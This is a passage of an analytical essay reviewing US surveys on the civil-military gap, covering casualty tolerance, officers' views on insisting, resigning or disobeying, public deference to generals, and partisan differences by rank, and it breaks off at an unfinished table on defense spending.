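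Much of the critics' anger was about earlier writing. In his 1994 essay "Out of Control", Kohn had written that the military was more alienated from its civilian leaders than at any time in American history. Peabody attacks that essay as alarmist but calls the Triangle study balanced, and says the study found gaps but no crisis. Peabody's definition of a crisis requires the two sides to keep trying to veto each other, or one side to disregard military needs or society's values without consulting the other. Differences of opinion about religion or morals meet neither condition. Huntington, whose theory the survey partly tested, also read it as showing no crisis but cause for concern.

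In their article, the project's directors, Feaver and Kohn, wrote that the divisions might harm military effectiveness "in certain circumstances". According to the overview of their book *Soldiers and Civilians*, which collected the project's studies, the contributors went further and concluded that the divisions had already harmed it. An opinion survey cannot establish that, because that would require evidence that operations went worse or units performed worse as a result of disagreement between officers and civilians.

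An editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested instead that if officers held views between those of the civilian elite and the general public, perhaps the elite was out of step. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the officer corps has drifted away from the country. It does not answer a concern about civilian control, because officers have a duty to obey the elected government whether or not its views are popular.

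Eliot Cohen offers a better way to judge the values findings. He argues that some difference is necessary, since no one wants pilots to go on strike, and the self-sacrifice and discipline needed in war do not fit easily with a society built on individual ambition. He also separates the culture of the armed forces from their dealings with other institutions and from decisions at the top of government. The military had been giving way on culture for decades, for example by opening almost every career field to women, but it remained powerful at the top, particularly over the shape of the forces and when to use them. This account fits RAND's finding that most differences disappeared on attitudes relevant to control and effectiveness. Officers and civilians disagreed about morals and religion, where officers had little power to impose their views, and that disagreement is weak evidence of what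 officers would do when a president wanted to send them to war.

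## When to use force and how many casualties to accept

The Triangle survey also covered when the United States should use force and how many American deaths a mission would be worth, the subject that bears most directly on civilian control. Feaver and Gelpi analyzed the answers in *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), which Bacevich called "important but not completely persuasive" in a review.

Officers favored using force against traditional security threats, such as an attack on an ally, but were more reluctant than the civilian elite to use it for humanitarian relief or peacekeeping. They also wanted more force in the missions they did support. In The Daily Beast's *Hagel and the Veteran Effect*, Feaver and Gelpi equate this combination with the Powell Doctrine, which holds that the country should fight rarely but decisively. Officers and veterans among the civilian elite supported the doctrine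 much more strongly than influential civilians who had never served.

Officers and elite civilians disagreed more about what the military should do than about what it can do. Feaver and Kohn report that elite civilians favored humanitarian operations somewhat more than officers did, but rated the military's ability to police a troubled country no higher. The size of the preference gap therefore depends on what a president wants to do. Sending a large force to defend an ally will meet little resistance, but sending a small one to keep the peace in a civil war may draw objections to both the mission and the size of the force.

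### The casualty question

The survey reminded respondents of earlier American losses: 43 deaths in Somalia, 383 in the Gulf War, roughly 54,000 in Korea, 58,000 in Vietnam and 400,000 in the Second World War. It then asked for the highest number of American military deaths that would be acceptable to achieve each of three goals. *The Casualty-Aversion Myth* (Lacquement, 2004) reprints the average answers of 623 officers, 683 nonveteran members of the civilian elite, and 1,001 members of the public.

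| Goal | Officers | Civilian elite | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilize a democratic government in Congo | 284 | 484 | 6,861 |
| Prevent Iraq from obtaining weapons of mass destruction | 6,016 | 19,045 | 29,853 |
| Defend Taiwan against a Chinese invasion | 17,425 | 17,554 | 20,172 |

For every mission, officers gave the lowest average, the civilian elite came next, and the public gave the highest, but the gaps between the groups varied. The civilian elite's average was 1.7 times the officers' for Congo and more than three times for Iraq, but the two were less than 1 percent apart for Taiwan. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that officers were two to four times as "casualty averse" as civilians, which is roughly right for Congo and Iraq but wrong for Taiwan.

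The groups also ranked the missions differently. Officers would accept nearly three times as many deaths to defend Taiwan as to disarm Iraq, but both civilian groups put Iraq first. Feaver and Gelpi suggested that the public was still responding to Presidents Bush and Clinton's efforts to demonize Saddam Hussein, and to Clinton's more conciliatory policy toward China. Officers may also have taken China more seriously. Horowitz and Stam (2012) report in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* that people with military experience in the Triangle data tended to see China as a greater threat than others did.

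### Averages and very large answers

The averages are a poor guide to what a typical person would accept. Answers can't go below zero but have no upper limit, so a few enormous ones can raise a whole group's average. Suppose seventeen of the 1,001 members of the public had answered 400,000, the Second World War figure they had just heard, and everyone else had answered zero. The average would be about 6,800, almost the same as the published figure for Congo, but the median, the middle answer when all are put in order, would be zero.

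The real answers were surely less lopsided than that, but the problem affects every comparison in the table. Members of the public had to pick a number on the telephone, and some probably took one from the list of past wars. Officers had more time and knew more about what such losses would mean. If the public gave more of the very large answers, the averages overstate the gap between the two groups. The medians for Taiwan could also differ, even though the averages are close.

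Feaver and Gelpi warned against reading the figures literally, since guessing how one would feel about casualties is different from seeing body bags. Mueller (2000), in *Public Opinion as a Constraint on U.S. Foreign Policy*, was more skeptical, calling the Congo figure a "remarkable conclusion, based on a single poll question". Mueller reviewed American deployments since 1941 and concluded that the public had never had much tolerance for losing lives where it saw little at stake. Polls from the time of the Gulf War suggested that Americans might have tolerated 1,000 to 2,000 battle deaths. Mueller guessed that the public might accept a hundred deaths or somewhat more in a later invasion to overthrow Saddam Hussein, whereas the survey's average for disarming Iraq was almost 30,000.

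Somalia was the main case in dispute. Eighteen Americans died in a firefight there in October 1993, and President Clinton soon announced a withdrawal. Mueller infers that Americans thought peace in Somalia was worth close to zero American lives. Lacquement relies on a study by Eric Larson, which found that the public wanted an orderly withdrawal rather than an immediate one, and wanted the question of prisoners settled first. Mueller accepts the point about prisoners. Both describe a public that weighs deaths against the stakes, but they disagree about how far a president can persuade the public that the stakes are high. Lacquement thinks leadership is crucial. Mueller points to Bosnia, where Clinton told Americans that the future of Europe was at risk and support for sending troops did not rise.

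The wording of the casualty question may explain some of the difference between the survey and these cases. The question was how many deaths would be acceptable "to achieve this goal", which invited respondents to assume that the mission would succeed. *Success Matters* (Feaver, Gelpi and Reifler, 2005) used polls about the Iraq war to show that tolerance for deaths depended on whether people thought the war was right and, even more, on whether they expected to win. In Somalia, the deaths came with evidence that the mission was going badly. The public's reaction therefore does not refute the survey, but it suggests that the survey's figures are too high for any mission whose success is in doubt.

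### Why officers accepted fewer deaths

The data give little support to the idea that officers accept fewer casualties than civilians because they do not want to die. Feaver and Gelpi found virtually no difference in casualty tolerance between officers in combat roles and those in support roles. Younger officers, who were more likely to see combat, accepted more deaths than senior ones. The makeup of the officer sample should also have raised its average tolerance, because women and older people tend to accept fewer casualties and the military has relatively few of either.

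Officers gave low numbers partly because they did not consider Iraq or Congo vital to the national interest. Those numbers reflect their opinion of the mission and are weak evidence of their attitude toward casualties in general. Having a friend or relative in the military also made people slightly more cautious. Feaver and Gelpi controlled for such factors and still found a significant difference between officers and the other groups.

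To explain the rest, Feaver and Kohn proposed that officers either lacked confidence in political leaders or believed that casualties would make an operation look like a failure whatever its outcome. A general who expects the White House to withdraw after the first bad week has good reason to oppose a mission, since any soldiers killed in it would have died for nothing. Another might oppose it for fear that a promotion board will count every death as a mistake. Feaver and Gelpi called this second attitude a "zero-defect mentality" and thought civilian leaders shared the blame for it. They also mentioned officers' sense of responsibility for their troops.

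The survey cannot determine which of these explanations is right. Senior officers' greater caution fits both distrust and fear of failure, because they have dealt more with politicians and are closer to the ranks where one setback can end a career. Researchers could separate the two by telling a random half of the officers that the president and Congress had promised to see the mission through. If distrust were the cause, those officers should accept more deaths than the rest. The answer would help a president, who can make such a promise but cannot quickly change how the services judge their commanders.

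Officers and the civilian elite agreed overwhelmingly that Americans would rarely tolerate heavy casualties. Lacquement quotes Major General William Nash, who said in 1996 that the public's low tolerance might be his "Achilles' heel" in Bosnia. Officers who believe this will expect a mission to lose support after the first deaths, even under a president they trust. Lacquement treats the belief as a myth that better information could correct. If Mueller is right, the belief was roughly accurate for missions like Bosnia, and officers had good reason to plan around it.

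Lacquement argues that this caution had drawbacks in Kosovo in 1999. NATO's pilots had to bomb from 15,000 feet, which made it harder to hit the right targets, and the Army's Apache attack helicopters never received permission to strike inside the province. Riskier tactics might have ended the war sooner, with fewer deaths overall. But President Clinton had announced on the first night that he did not intend to use ground troops, so officers were not solely responsible for the caution. Similarly, Mueller reports that before the Gulf War, President Bush got his commanders to agree to a casualty limit that implied at most about 2,000 deaths. That is a third of the number the Triangle officers would later accept to disarm Iraq. The civilians who give orders may be closer to officers in how many casualties they would accept than the survey's civilian elite was, perhaps because they expect voters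 to blame them for the deaths.

### Veterans in office

In *Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick?*, Gelpi and Feaver (2002) tested whether the difference of opinion between officers and civilians affects foreign policy. Serving officers do not decide whether to go to war, so they studied veterans in political office, whose opinions on the use of force could be expected to resemble those of officers. Earlier research had shown that veterans' opinions were closer to those of officers than to those of civilians who had never served. Gelpi and Feaver compared the international disputes that involved the United States between 1816 and 1992 with the share of veterans in Congress and the Cabinet.

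The United States was less likely to initiate force when more veterans held office, but when it did, it tended to use a higher level of force if the share of veterans was larger. Feaver and Gelpi found the same pattern of fighting rarely but decisively in the survey. Feaver and Kohn describe the effect on initiation as statistically stronger than many other factors known to influence the use of force. Because the number of veterans in office was falling, they expected the country to keep entering conflicts at a high rate.

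The finding is limited as evidence about civilian control, because a veteran in the Cabinet is one of the civilians who give the orders. It shows that leaders with military backgrounds make different decisions, not that officers resist leaders who lack such backgrounds. The evidence also comes only from the United States, where the share of veterans rises after a major war and then declines over decades. American power and the kinds of conflict the country faced changed over the same periods, so the effect of veterans is hard to isolate.

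Other studies support the idea that military experience affects views on starting a war differently from views on continuing one. In data on the early Cold War that the political scientist Richard Betts collected and Horowitz and Stam reexamined, senior officers other than field commanders were no more eager than civilians to send troops, but they were more willing to escalate once a war had begun. *Military Experience and Casualty Sensitivity in Elite Discourse* (2025) analyzed 36,456 congressional speeches that mentioned the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and found strong evidence that members of Congress who were not veterans became more critical after constituents died. Its theory was that veterans know more about war and so are less likely to change their minds when casualties occur. If so, veterans may be harder to persuade to go to war but steadier in their support afterward, and a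 survey question about acceptable deaths, asked before a war, would measure only the first tendency.

### Caution under civilian oversight

The survey and the veterans study both treat caution as something people learn in the military. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?*, argues that it may instead result from strong civilian oversight. Officers can have strong incentives to promote war, but they will hold back if civilians can punish them for a failed one. If soldiers were cautious by nature, states with weak civilian control of the military should start fewer conflicts. Sechser compared states and found instead that those with strong civilian control were, on average, less likely to start military action.

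This matters for interpreting the Triangle survey, because every officer in it served under firm civilian control, and no American survey has measured what officers would want without it. In Feaver's model, the threat of punishment changes what officers do but not what they prefer. If Sechser is right, years under that threat may also shape the opinions officers report, and those opinions might become more warlike without it. Comparing states cannot prove this, because countries with weak civilian control also differ from the United States in many other ways.

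Horowitz and Stam studied individual leaders, so they could separate the effects of military service from those of combat. They collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004, and counted how often each started a militarized dispute, meaning a military challenge to another state that may fall short of war. They then estimated the yearly probability of starting one, adjusting for factors such as the country's power, its form of government, the leader's age and whether other states had recently challenged the country.

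| Leader's background | Share of observations with a dispute started | Estimated yearly probability after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| No military service | 14% | 12% |
| Service with combat | 22% | 13% |
| Service without combat | 24% | 18% |

Leaders who had served without seeing combat were the most likely of the three groups to start disputes. Horowitz and Stam estimate that these leaders were 55 percent more likely to do so than leaders with no service, and give Kaiser Wilhelm II and George W. Bush as examples. They argue that service makes people comfortable with military force, while combat also teaches them the harm it does. Former rebels were also prone to starting disputes, which Horowitz and Stam attribute partly to the willingness to take risks that rebellion requires.

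These results conflict with a simple reading of the veterans study, in which veterans are more cautious than civilians. After adjustment, leaders who had seen combat were about as likely to start disputes as those who had never served, and veterans without combat experience were more likely to. But the studies differ in scope. Gelpi and Feaver examined the makeup of a whole American political elite, while Horowitz and Stam examined single leaders in many countries, so an American Congress full of combat veterans might still restrain a president. The share of veterans in office now looks like a crude measure, though, because it leaves out what they did in the military.

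Horowitz and Stam's results for different kinds of government are closer to Sechser's. In military regimes and extreme autocracies, leaders with combat experience were more likely to start disputes. The link between combat experience and behavior therefore depends on the political system. Oversight may be the reason, but Horowitz and Stam also suggest selection, because veterans who reach the top where people win power by violence are likely to be unusually aggressive. Under either explanation, the caution of American officers may not be typical of soldiers everywhere.

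The Triangle figures also may not describe American officers today, because the survey took place before the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?* reports a 2021 survey of 470 active-duty officers. It asked about the proper role of military force, American engagement abroad, the direction of national security over the next decade, and the causes and costs of future conflicts. The answers confirmed parts of Huntington's contrast between soldiers and society, but they also revealed important differences missing from the traditional picture of the gap. The study covered general beliefs about foreign policy and compared officers only with the public, so it does not update Feaver and Gelpi's comparison with the civilian elite. They found officers more reluctant than elite civilians to intervene and almost equally willing to accept deaths in defense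 of Taiwan.

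## Who should have the last word: surveys on civilian control

Researchers have to ask about authority directly, because a general who opposes an intervention may still believe that the president is entitled to order it, and one who supports it may think that officers should decide how to fight it. The Triangle survey included such a question, and officers were more committed to civilian control than civilians were. About 8 percent of officers thought that high-ranking officers should have the final say on whether to use force, compared with 44 percent of the public.

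### Advise, advocate or insist

The survey also asked officers what military leaders should do while civilians are deciding on the use of force. *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States* (Kohn 2002) lists the choices as being neutral, advising, advocating, or insisting on having their way. Half or more of the active-duty officers chose "insist" on four matters. Eliot Cohen's essay in *The National Interest* gives figures for three of them: 50 percent on setting rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may fire, 52 percent on developing an exit strategy, and 63 percent on deciding what kinds of units to use. The fourth was making sure that clear political and military goals exist.

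Kohn argued that "insist," as used in the questionnaire, meant that officers should try to compel civilians to accept their recommendations. Many officers whom Feaver and Kohn briefed rejected this interpretation, but many of them then defended insistence anyway, citing *Dereliction of Duty*, H. R. McMaster's history of the Joint Chiefs under President Johnson. They took it to mean that officers should insist that civilians follow their advice, and should resign in protest if a president pursues a reckless policy. Kohn, who had supervised McMaster's doctoral work, replied that in the book McMaster asks officers only to give their superiors frank advice and Congress honest answers. In a note, Kohn conceded that McMaster hints that the Army's chief of staff might have been justified in resigning.

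Part of the difficulty is that the four matters differ. An officer who insists on clear goals wants civilians to decide what the goals are, while one who insists on particular units wants to control the decision itself. The choice of units is also the most technical of the four matters, which may be why it drew the largest share. Rules of engagement and exit strategies are partly political, because they affect how many foreign civilians die and how long the country stays. Cohen objects to leaving such matters to officers because, he argues, military judgment depends heavily on the politics of each situation.

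The 8 percent figure supports the officers' milder reading. If half of them had wanted to impose their will on civilians, more than 8 percent would probably have claimed the final say. But the support is limited, because that question was about whether to use force, while most of the "insist" items were about how to use it. An officer could consistently let civilians decide whether to use force and still claim the decision about how.

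Answers about leaks are a better guide to how far officers would go. Thirty-nine percent of active-duty officers thought it acceptable to leak unclassified information to the press if it exposed a policy that might lead to disaster for the country, and 30 percent if it might prevent unnecessary casualties. About four in ten said leaking was never acceptable. A substantial minority would therefore condone going around civilian leaders, but the majority who chose "insist" does not show that most officers would. The "insist" question also did not cover the most important point, which is what an officer should do after civilians have listened and refused.

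### Lawful orders that officers think are wrong

Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* describes an anonymous online survey of 221 officers at three of the five war colleges, conducted between August 2020 and May 2021. Most were lieutenant colonels and colonels with about twenty years of service, and roughly three-quarters were in the Army. Just over 87 percent believed a senior officer could, in some circumstances, disobey a lawful order that was immoral or unwise and still be loyal to a higher good. Slightly more than a third thought officers in such a situation had a moral obligation to disobey and publicly resign.

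These answers concern lawful orders. Troops have a duty to refuse illegal ones, and Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They're Aware of Their Duty* reports that most of those in a 2025 poll knew this. The phrase "immoral or unwise" combines two different reasons for refusing. An officer who would refuse to help torture a prisoner but would carry out a foolish deployment has to give the same answer as one who would refuse both. Refusing an order merely because it is unwise conflicts most plainly with Feaver's principle that civilians have the right to be wrong.

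The questionnaire then described several orders, all of them lawful, and asked officers how likely they were to resign.

| Order or policy in the scenario | Likely or very likely to resign | Even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Use the military to support one faction during civil unrest | 55% | not reported |
| Target the families of suspected terrorists | 52% | not reported |
| Intern citizens who came from "high-threat countries" | 43% | 19% |
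| Help foreign forces use interrogation methods that resemble torture | 39% | 30% |
| Fight an unnecessary war with unachievable aims | 36% | 24% |

Several scenarios stipulated that the officer was right that the internment would not reduce the threat, that the interrogations would produce little of value, or that the aims of the war were out of reach. A real president who gives such an order will dispute this, and may have intelligence that the officer lacks. The percentages therefore apply to officers who are certain of their judgment, and probably overstate how many would resign in a real dispute.

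Resigning also differs from shirking, because an officer who leaves quietly, as 53 percent would have preferred to do, allows the president to appoint someone more willing. Kohn objects to resigning when the reasons become public, because the officer is then using the prestige of the profession against a civilian decision. But resigning interferes less than staying and obstructing the order. About 35 percent supported "slow-rolling", or carrying out an order as slowly as possible, and 66 percent would have gone around the chain of command to influence the outcome. Roughly one in five supported steps to undermine the order, and about 15 percent were inclined to disobey it and then resign publicly or wait to be fired. Nearly six times as many officers thought disobedience could be justified as leaned toward it themselves.

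The 87 percent figure may not be typical even of war-college students. Only 18.4 percent of the roughly 1,200 officers at the three colleges replied. If all the others would have disagreed with the statement, the true share would be about 16 percent. That is an extreme assumption, but officers with strong opinions about dissent were probably more likely to reply. The colleges also barred any analysis by party. The survey ran from the last months of Donald Trump's first term into the first months of Joe Biden's, so such an analysis might have shown whether officers became more willing to disobey when they disliked the president.

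The belief that officers should refuse lawful but immoral orders is well established in military education. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* recounts the Marine officer Andrew Milburn's argument that officers must openly disobey immoral orders, even legal ones, as a check on foolish civilian authority. Kohn called Milburn's essay "an attack on military professionalism". *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, which draws on six months of observation and interviews at a military college, describes an influential interpretation of the profession's code under which officers should refuse a lawful but unethical order and can cite the Constitution as their reason. Officers who accept this interpretation would not see refusal as an attack on the constitutional system.

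Feaver and Kohn (2021) observe in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* that senior officers support the principle of civilian control but have thought little about how it works. This may explain why so many officers endorse both civilian control and a right to disobey. The law does not settle every case either. In *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, Maurer (2025) describes the legal confusion that arises when a senior commander defies an apparently lawful order that threatens civil liberties at home.

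### West Point cadets and the list experiment

A survey at West Point raised the opposite worry, that future officers might obey too readily. Risa Brooks, Michael Robinson and Heidi Urben surveyed about 1,470 second- and third-year cadets in December 2019 and January 2020. According to Military Times' *First survey of West Point cadets' attitudes about civil-military relations raises concerns* (2020), 28 percent indicated that they would not "resist civilian orders that threaten the country's democratic traditions."

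The military lawyer Eugene Fidell told Military Times that the question was vague, and he was right. An order that threatens democratic traditions could be an illegal command to stop an election or a legal request to appear beside a candidate. "Resist" could mean objecting in private or refusing to move. A cadet who would refuse the illegal command but comply with the request after objecting has no obvious answer. The 28 percent may include cadets who would obey any order and others who believe that courts and voters, not lieutenants, should protect democracy.

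Cadets may also hide their opinions, since they live under military discipline and know that their instructors care about these norms. The direction of any resulting bias is hard to guess, because West Point teaches both obedience to civilians and loyalty to the Constitution. The first version of the study, *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above?* (2020), therefore included a list experiment, which lets people report a sensitive opinion without anyone learning that they hold it.

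In an invented example, half of the 1,470 cadets, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy watching football." They report how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four statements and a fifth, "I would obey an order that threatened democratic traditions." If the first group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the second with 2.38, the fifth statement accounts for the difference of 0.28, so about 28 percent of cadets agree with it. A cadet who answers "three" does not reveal whether the sensitive statement is among them.

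This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the cadets' counts have a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error in the example is about ten points, so the true share could be from 18 to 38 percent. Asking all 1,470 cadets directly would give a margin of two to three points. The method also assumes that adding the fifth statement does not change how cadets answer the other four, and it does not hide the views of anyone who agrees with all five. Its main advantage is that researchers can compare the result with the answers to a direct question. A large difference suggests that cadets were concealing their views.

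The published version, *What Makes a Military Professional?* (Brooks, Robinson and Urben 2022), sorted the cadets into five groups by how they viewed professional norms. About a quarter had "motivated" norms, meaning they followed the rules when convenient and dropped them when they clashed with their party loyalties. Other results were more reassuring to supporters of traditional professionalism. Only 13 percent of cadets thought it acceptable for service members to discuss politics on social media, and only 11 percent would hold civilian policymakers responsible for whether the country wins or loses its wars. The second result contrasts sharply with the belief among officers after Vietnam that civilians had lost that war for them.

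### Feeling superior to civilian society

Some officers may resist civilian authority because they look down on civilians. In the Triangle survey, 75 percent of officers agreed that civilians would benefit from adopting more military values and customs, compared with 29 percent of the civilian elite and 37 percent of the public. Kohn considered this attitude dangerous because he believed the armed forces exist to defend society rather than to shape its values.

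In *Twice the Citizen*, Brooks and Sharan Grewal (2022) theorize that military personnel who consider their own culture superior have less confidence in civilian leaders' abilities and motives, and therefore favor limits on those leaders' authority. These limits include public appeals, insistence on military advice and reserved policy areas. Brooks and Grewal tested the theory on 2,901 officers and cadets from the Triangle survey, 275 veterans surveyed in 2014, and 770 West Point cadets surveyed in 2020. In all three groups, they found large and robust correlations between belief in the superiority of military culture and support for such limits.

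A correlation does not show that feelings of superiority cause the other attitudes. The influence could run the other way, for example if an officer who has watched officials ignore good advice comes to think less of civilians in general. Something else, such as distrust of the president, could also cause both. Suppose that 100 officers distrust the president and 100 trust him. Among those who distrust him, 80 feel superior to civilians and 60 favor insisting on military advice. Among those who trust him, 40 feel superior and 30 favor insisting. Within each group, officers who feel superior are no more likely than the others to favor insisting. But across both groups combined, 50 percent of the officers who feel superior favor insisting, compared with 37.5 percent of the rest.

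Researchers usually deal with this problem by comparing officers who trust the president equally. That would not settle the matter here, because in Brooks and Grewal's theory a sense of superiority leads officers to distrust civilian leaders, and that distrust leads them to support limits. Holding trust constant would remove that effect along with any false correlation.

The officers answered under Bill Clinton, the veterans under Barack Obama, and the cadets under Donald Trump in 2020. If the correlation came only from Republicans' dislike of Democratic presidents, it should have weakened or disappeared in that last survey, since most West Point cadets who named a major party were Republicans. It did not disappear, so that explanation is less likely, but the correlation could still have another common cause, such as a general tendency to agree with questionnaire statements.

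An experiment could test the theory more directly. In 2019 the acting defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan, told Naval Academy graduates that they were the "best and the brightest in America". Researchers could show such a speech to a random half of a class and a neutral one to the rest, then ask everyone about civilian authority. If the praise made cadets more willing to limit that authority, earlier differences between the two halves could not explain the effect. That would be useful to know because officials could stop giving such speeches more easily than they could change cadets' politics.

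### What the public wants

Civilian control also depends on what civilians think of it. In June 2021, Krebs and Ralston asked 913 Americans several of the Triangle questions (*More Deferential but Also More Political*, 2021). The share who agreed that high-ranking civilians should have the final say on using force had fallen from 53 to 43 percent. The changes by party were more varied.

| Opinion | Republicans, 1998–99 | Republicans, 2021 | Democrats, 1998–99 | Democrats, 2021 |
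|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree that civilians should have the final say on using force | about 30% | 15% | about 30% | 24% |
| Strongly agree that service members should be free to express political views in public | 52% | 23% | 59% | 35% |
| Agree that the military may publicly advocate the military policies it favors | 89% | 69% | 78% | 71% |
| Agree that service members should not publicly criticize senior civilian officials | 60% | 72% | 68% | 64% |

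The ten-point fall in support for a civilian final say is too large to attribute to chance in samples of this size, but the public answered by telephone in 1998 and online in 2021, and people tend to give stronger answers to an interviewer than to a screen. This change in method could explain why strong agreement fell on both of the first two statements in the table, although one supports civilian authority and the other gives soldiers more political freedom. The online survey may also have made it easier to stay neutral. In that survey, 37 percent agreed that civilian control was "absolutely safe and secure" and 48 percent disagreed, leaving about 15 percent who did neither. In the Triangle survey, nearly everyone took a side on the final say.

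The change among Republicans on the last two statements is harder to explain this way. They became 20 points less likely to accept public advocacy by the military and 12 points more likely to oppose public criticism of civilian leaders. A general reluctance to agree with statements online would have lowered both figures. Krebs and Ralston attribute the change to attacks by Trump and conservative commentators, who came to portray senior generals as "woke". One of their examples, General Mark Milley's defense of teaching about systemic racism, came in the same month as the survey, so it may have been too late to influence many respondents.

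Krebs and his colleagues had also surveyed 1,921 Americans in 2019, when Trump was president. They asked what a president should do when he thinks a military mission is worthwhile but his advisers object, or when they approve of a mission he thinks is not worthwhile. Respondents could say that the president should follow the advice anyway or only if he agreed with it. The appendix to *No Right to Be Wrong* gives the share who said he should follow it anyway.

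| Whose advice the president should follow despite disagreeing | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officers who object to a mission | 39% | 51% | 59% |
| Civilian advisers who object to a mission | 26% | 34% | 49% |
| Senior officers who approve of a mission | 31% | 37% | 49% |
| Civilian advisers who approve of a mission | 23% | 27% | 38% |

Many respondents evidently wanted the president to give way to advisers of any kind, so only part of this deference was specific to the military. Still, respondents in every party deferred more to officers than to civilian advisers. They were also more willing to let officers stop a mission than start one, which suggests some saw military advice mainly as a safeguard against a reckless war. Because the question offered only two answers, the results may overstate how firmly people held these views.

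In 2019 Democrats were more deferential to the military than Republicans were, although they trusted it less. Krebs and his colleagues concluded that Democrats hoped officers would restrain Trump, and answers to a repeated survey question support this. In 2013, under Obama, 34 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats thought that a wartime president "should basically follow the advice of the generals". By 2019 the figures were 11 and 28 percent. The researchers predicted that the parties would switch again under Biden. Krebs and Ralston acknowledge that this prediction was wrong about public advocacy and criticism, but in 2021 fewer Republicans than Democrats strongly supported giving civilians the final say, roughly as the prediction implied.

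These results make it harder to define a civilian preference. Suppose a president wants to send troops abroad, the generals object, and half the public thinks the president should do as the generals advise. Those citizens may have no opinion of their own about the mission. A survey that compared them with officers would find almost no gap, while the gap between the officers and the president would be unchanged. And because the public's deference depends partly on who is president, it is better evidence of which leaders people trust than of a settled wish to transfer authority to the military. Voters also chose the president, and a general cannot cite a poll as their authorization to override an elected leader. For civilian control, the relevant preference is still that of the officials who give the orders.

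Public deference can nevertheless make the military less likely to obey those officials. In September 1998, 68 percent of the public respondents in the Triangle survey said military leaders would, at least some of the time, try to avoid carrying out orders they opposed. A president who punishes a general for this has to justify the punishment to voters who may have expected the conduct and may side with the general. In Feaver's terms, this lowers the chance of punishment. In the earlier peacekeeping example, the army gave an honest estimate because its expected penalty for padding, 10 units, exceeded its gain of 6. If the general's popularity halved the chance of punishment from 40 to 20 percent, the expected penalty would fall to 5 and the army would pad its estimate, even though it disagreed with the president no more than before.

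## Rank and party: the 2004 Army survey and its successors

Nearly all the military respondents in the surveys described so far were officers or cadets, and most of the officers were senior or likely to become senior. But officers make up only about 14 percent of the Army, and those ranked major or higher about 6 percent. Jason Dempsey, an Army infantry officer studying for a doctorate at Columbia University, thought the public was mistaking this small group's politics for those of the whole force. In 2004 he and the Columbia political scientist Robert Shapiro surveyed soldiers of nearly every rank. Dempsey described the results in *Private Opinions* (The New Republic, 2008), calling the study the first random-sample survey to include enlisted soldiers and junior officers as well as their superiors.

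According to Hond's *You and Whose Army?* (2010), Dempsey mailed a questionnaire of 81 multiple-choice items in the spring and summer of 2004 to soldiers drawn at random from the Army's personnel database. About 45 percent replied, giving a sample of 1,188. Dempsey left out generals and command sergeants major because they were too few to stay anonymous, and the newest privates because they were hard to reach. Soldiers then in a combat zone were also left out, but this did less harm than it might have because about a third of the respondents had recently served in Iraq or Afghanistan. Dempsey weighted the answers to match the makeup of the Army.

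### A large gap inside a small one

The Army did not let Dempsey ask directly about party affiliation, so he inferred it from other answers. His figures on party are therefore less reliable than those on ideology. His civilian figures come from a 2004 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

| Group | Share of the Army | Conservative | Identified with either major party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 14% | 63% | about 67% |
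| Enlisted soldiers | 86% | 32% | 37% |
| Civilians | – | 37% | 65% |

Officers were 26 points more likely than civilians to call themselves conservative, while enlisted soldiers were 5 points less likely. The gap for the whole Army is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

0.14 × 26 − 0.86 × 5 = 3.6 − 4.3 = −0.7

By this calculation, about 36 percent of the Army was conservative, compared with 37 percent of civilians, a difference too small to detect with a sample of this size. The large gap between officers and civilians almost disappears in the Army-wide figure because enlisted soldiers outnumber officers six to one and differed from civilians in the opposite direction.

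Dempsey's data confirm what the Triangle survey found about officers but contradict what many people concluded from it about soldiers. About two-thirds of majors and higher-ranking officers were conservative, as in earlier studies. The average for all officers was 63 percent, which implies that roughly 60 percent of lieutenants and captains were conservative too. The main ideological divide was therefore between officers and enlisted soldiers. Officers were still significantly more likely than enlisted soldiers to be conservative after Dempsey controlled for factors such as race and sex.

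The relevant figure depends on the kind of shirking. A president worried about slanted advice should look at the figure for the senior officers who give it, however few they are. The Army-wide average is a better guide to how the troops might receive an order that thousands of them have to carry out.

In the Army, 11 percent identified as Democrats, compared with 33 percent of civilians. Since 43 percent of the Army and 65 percent of civilians identified with one of the two parties, about 32 percent of each group must have been Republicans. Republicans therefore outnumbered Democrats by nearly three to one in the Army but were about even with them among civilians, a difference that comparing only the Republican shares would miss. *Taking Aim at the Military Vote* (Langer 2008) describes the same pattern among enlisted soldiers, who were about as likely as the public to be Republicans but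 less likely to be Democrats and more likely to be independents.

Among officers, Republican loyalty was strongest in the highest ranks. Dempsey thought this was probably generational, because the senior officers of 2004 had joined when Republicans had a strong advantage on defense. Officers who had joined after 2001 were almost as likely to be Democrats as Republicans.

### What the labels meant

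Many officers who called themselves conservative gave moderate answers about spending on Social Security, health care and education, and about gun control, affirmative action and the death penalty. A third of the officers who gave consistently liberal answers still called themselves conservative. Dempsey suggested that calling oneself conservative was partly a cultural norm among officers. If so, the 26-point gap in ideology overstates how much officers and civilians disagreed about policy.

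Party also poorly predicted the opinions that matter most for civilian control. Dempsey found that officers seemed to form their views on the appropriate uses of the military independently of their party. This suggests that a Republican officer corps would not resist an intervention merely because a Democratic president had ordered it. Party did matter for views on spending. Most Republican officers wanted a larger defense budget, while Democratic officers were divided, and there were smaller partisan splits over homeland security and foreign aid.

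Civilians disagreed about the defense budget along similar lines. Kori Schake of the Hoover Institution and James Mattis, a retired Marine general, commissioned two surveys of the public for their book *Warriors and Citizens* (2016). For the first, YouGov (2013) questioned 1,000 Americans that November, including 388 Democrats and 217 Republicans.

| Spending on | Democrats: increase | Democrats: decrease | Republicans: increase | Republicans: decrease |
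|---|---|---|---|---|
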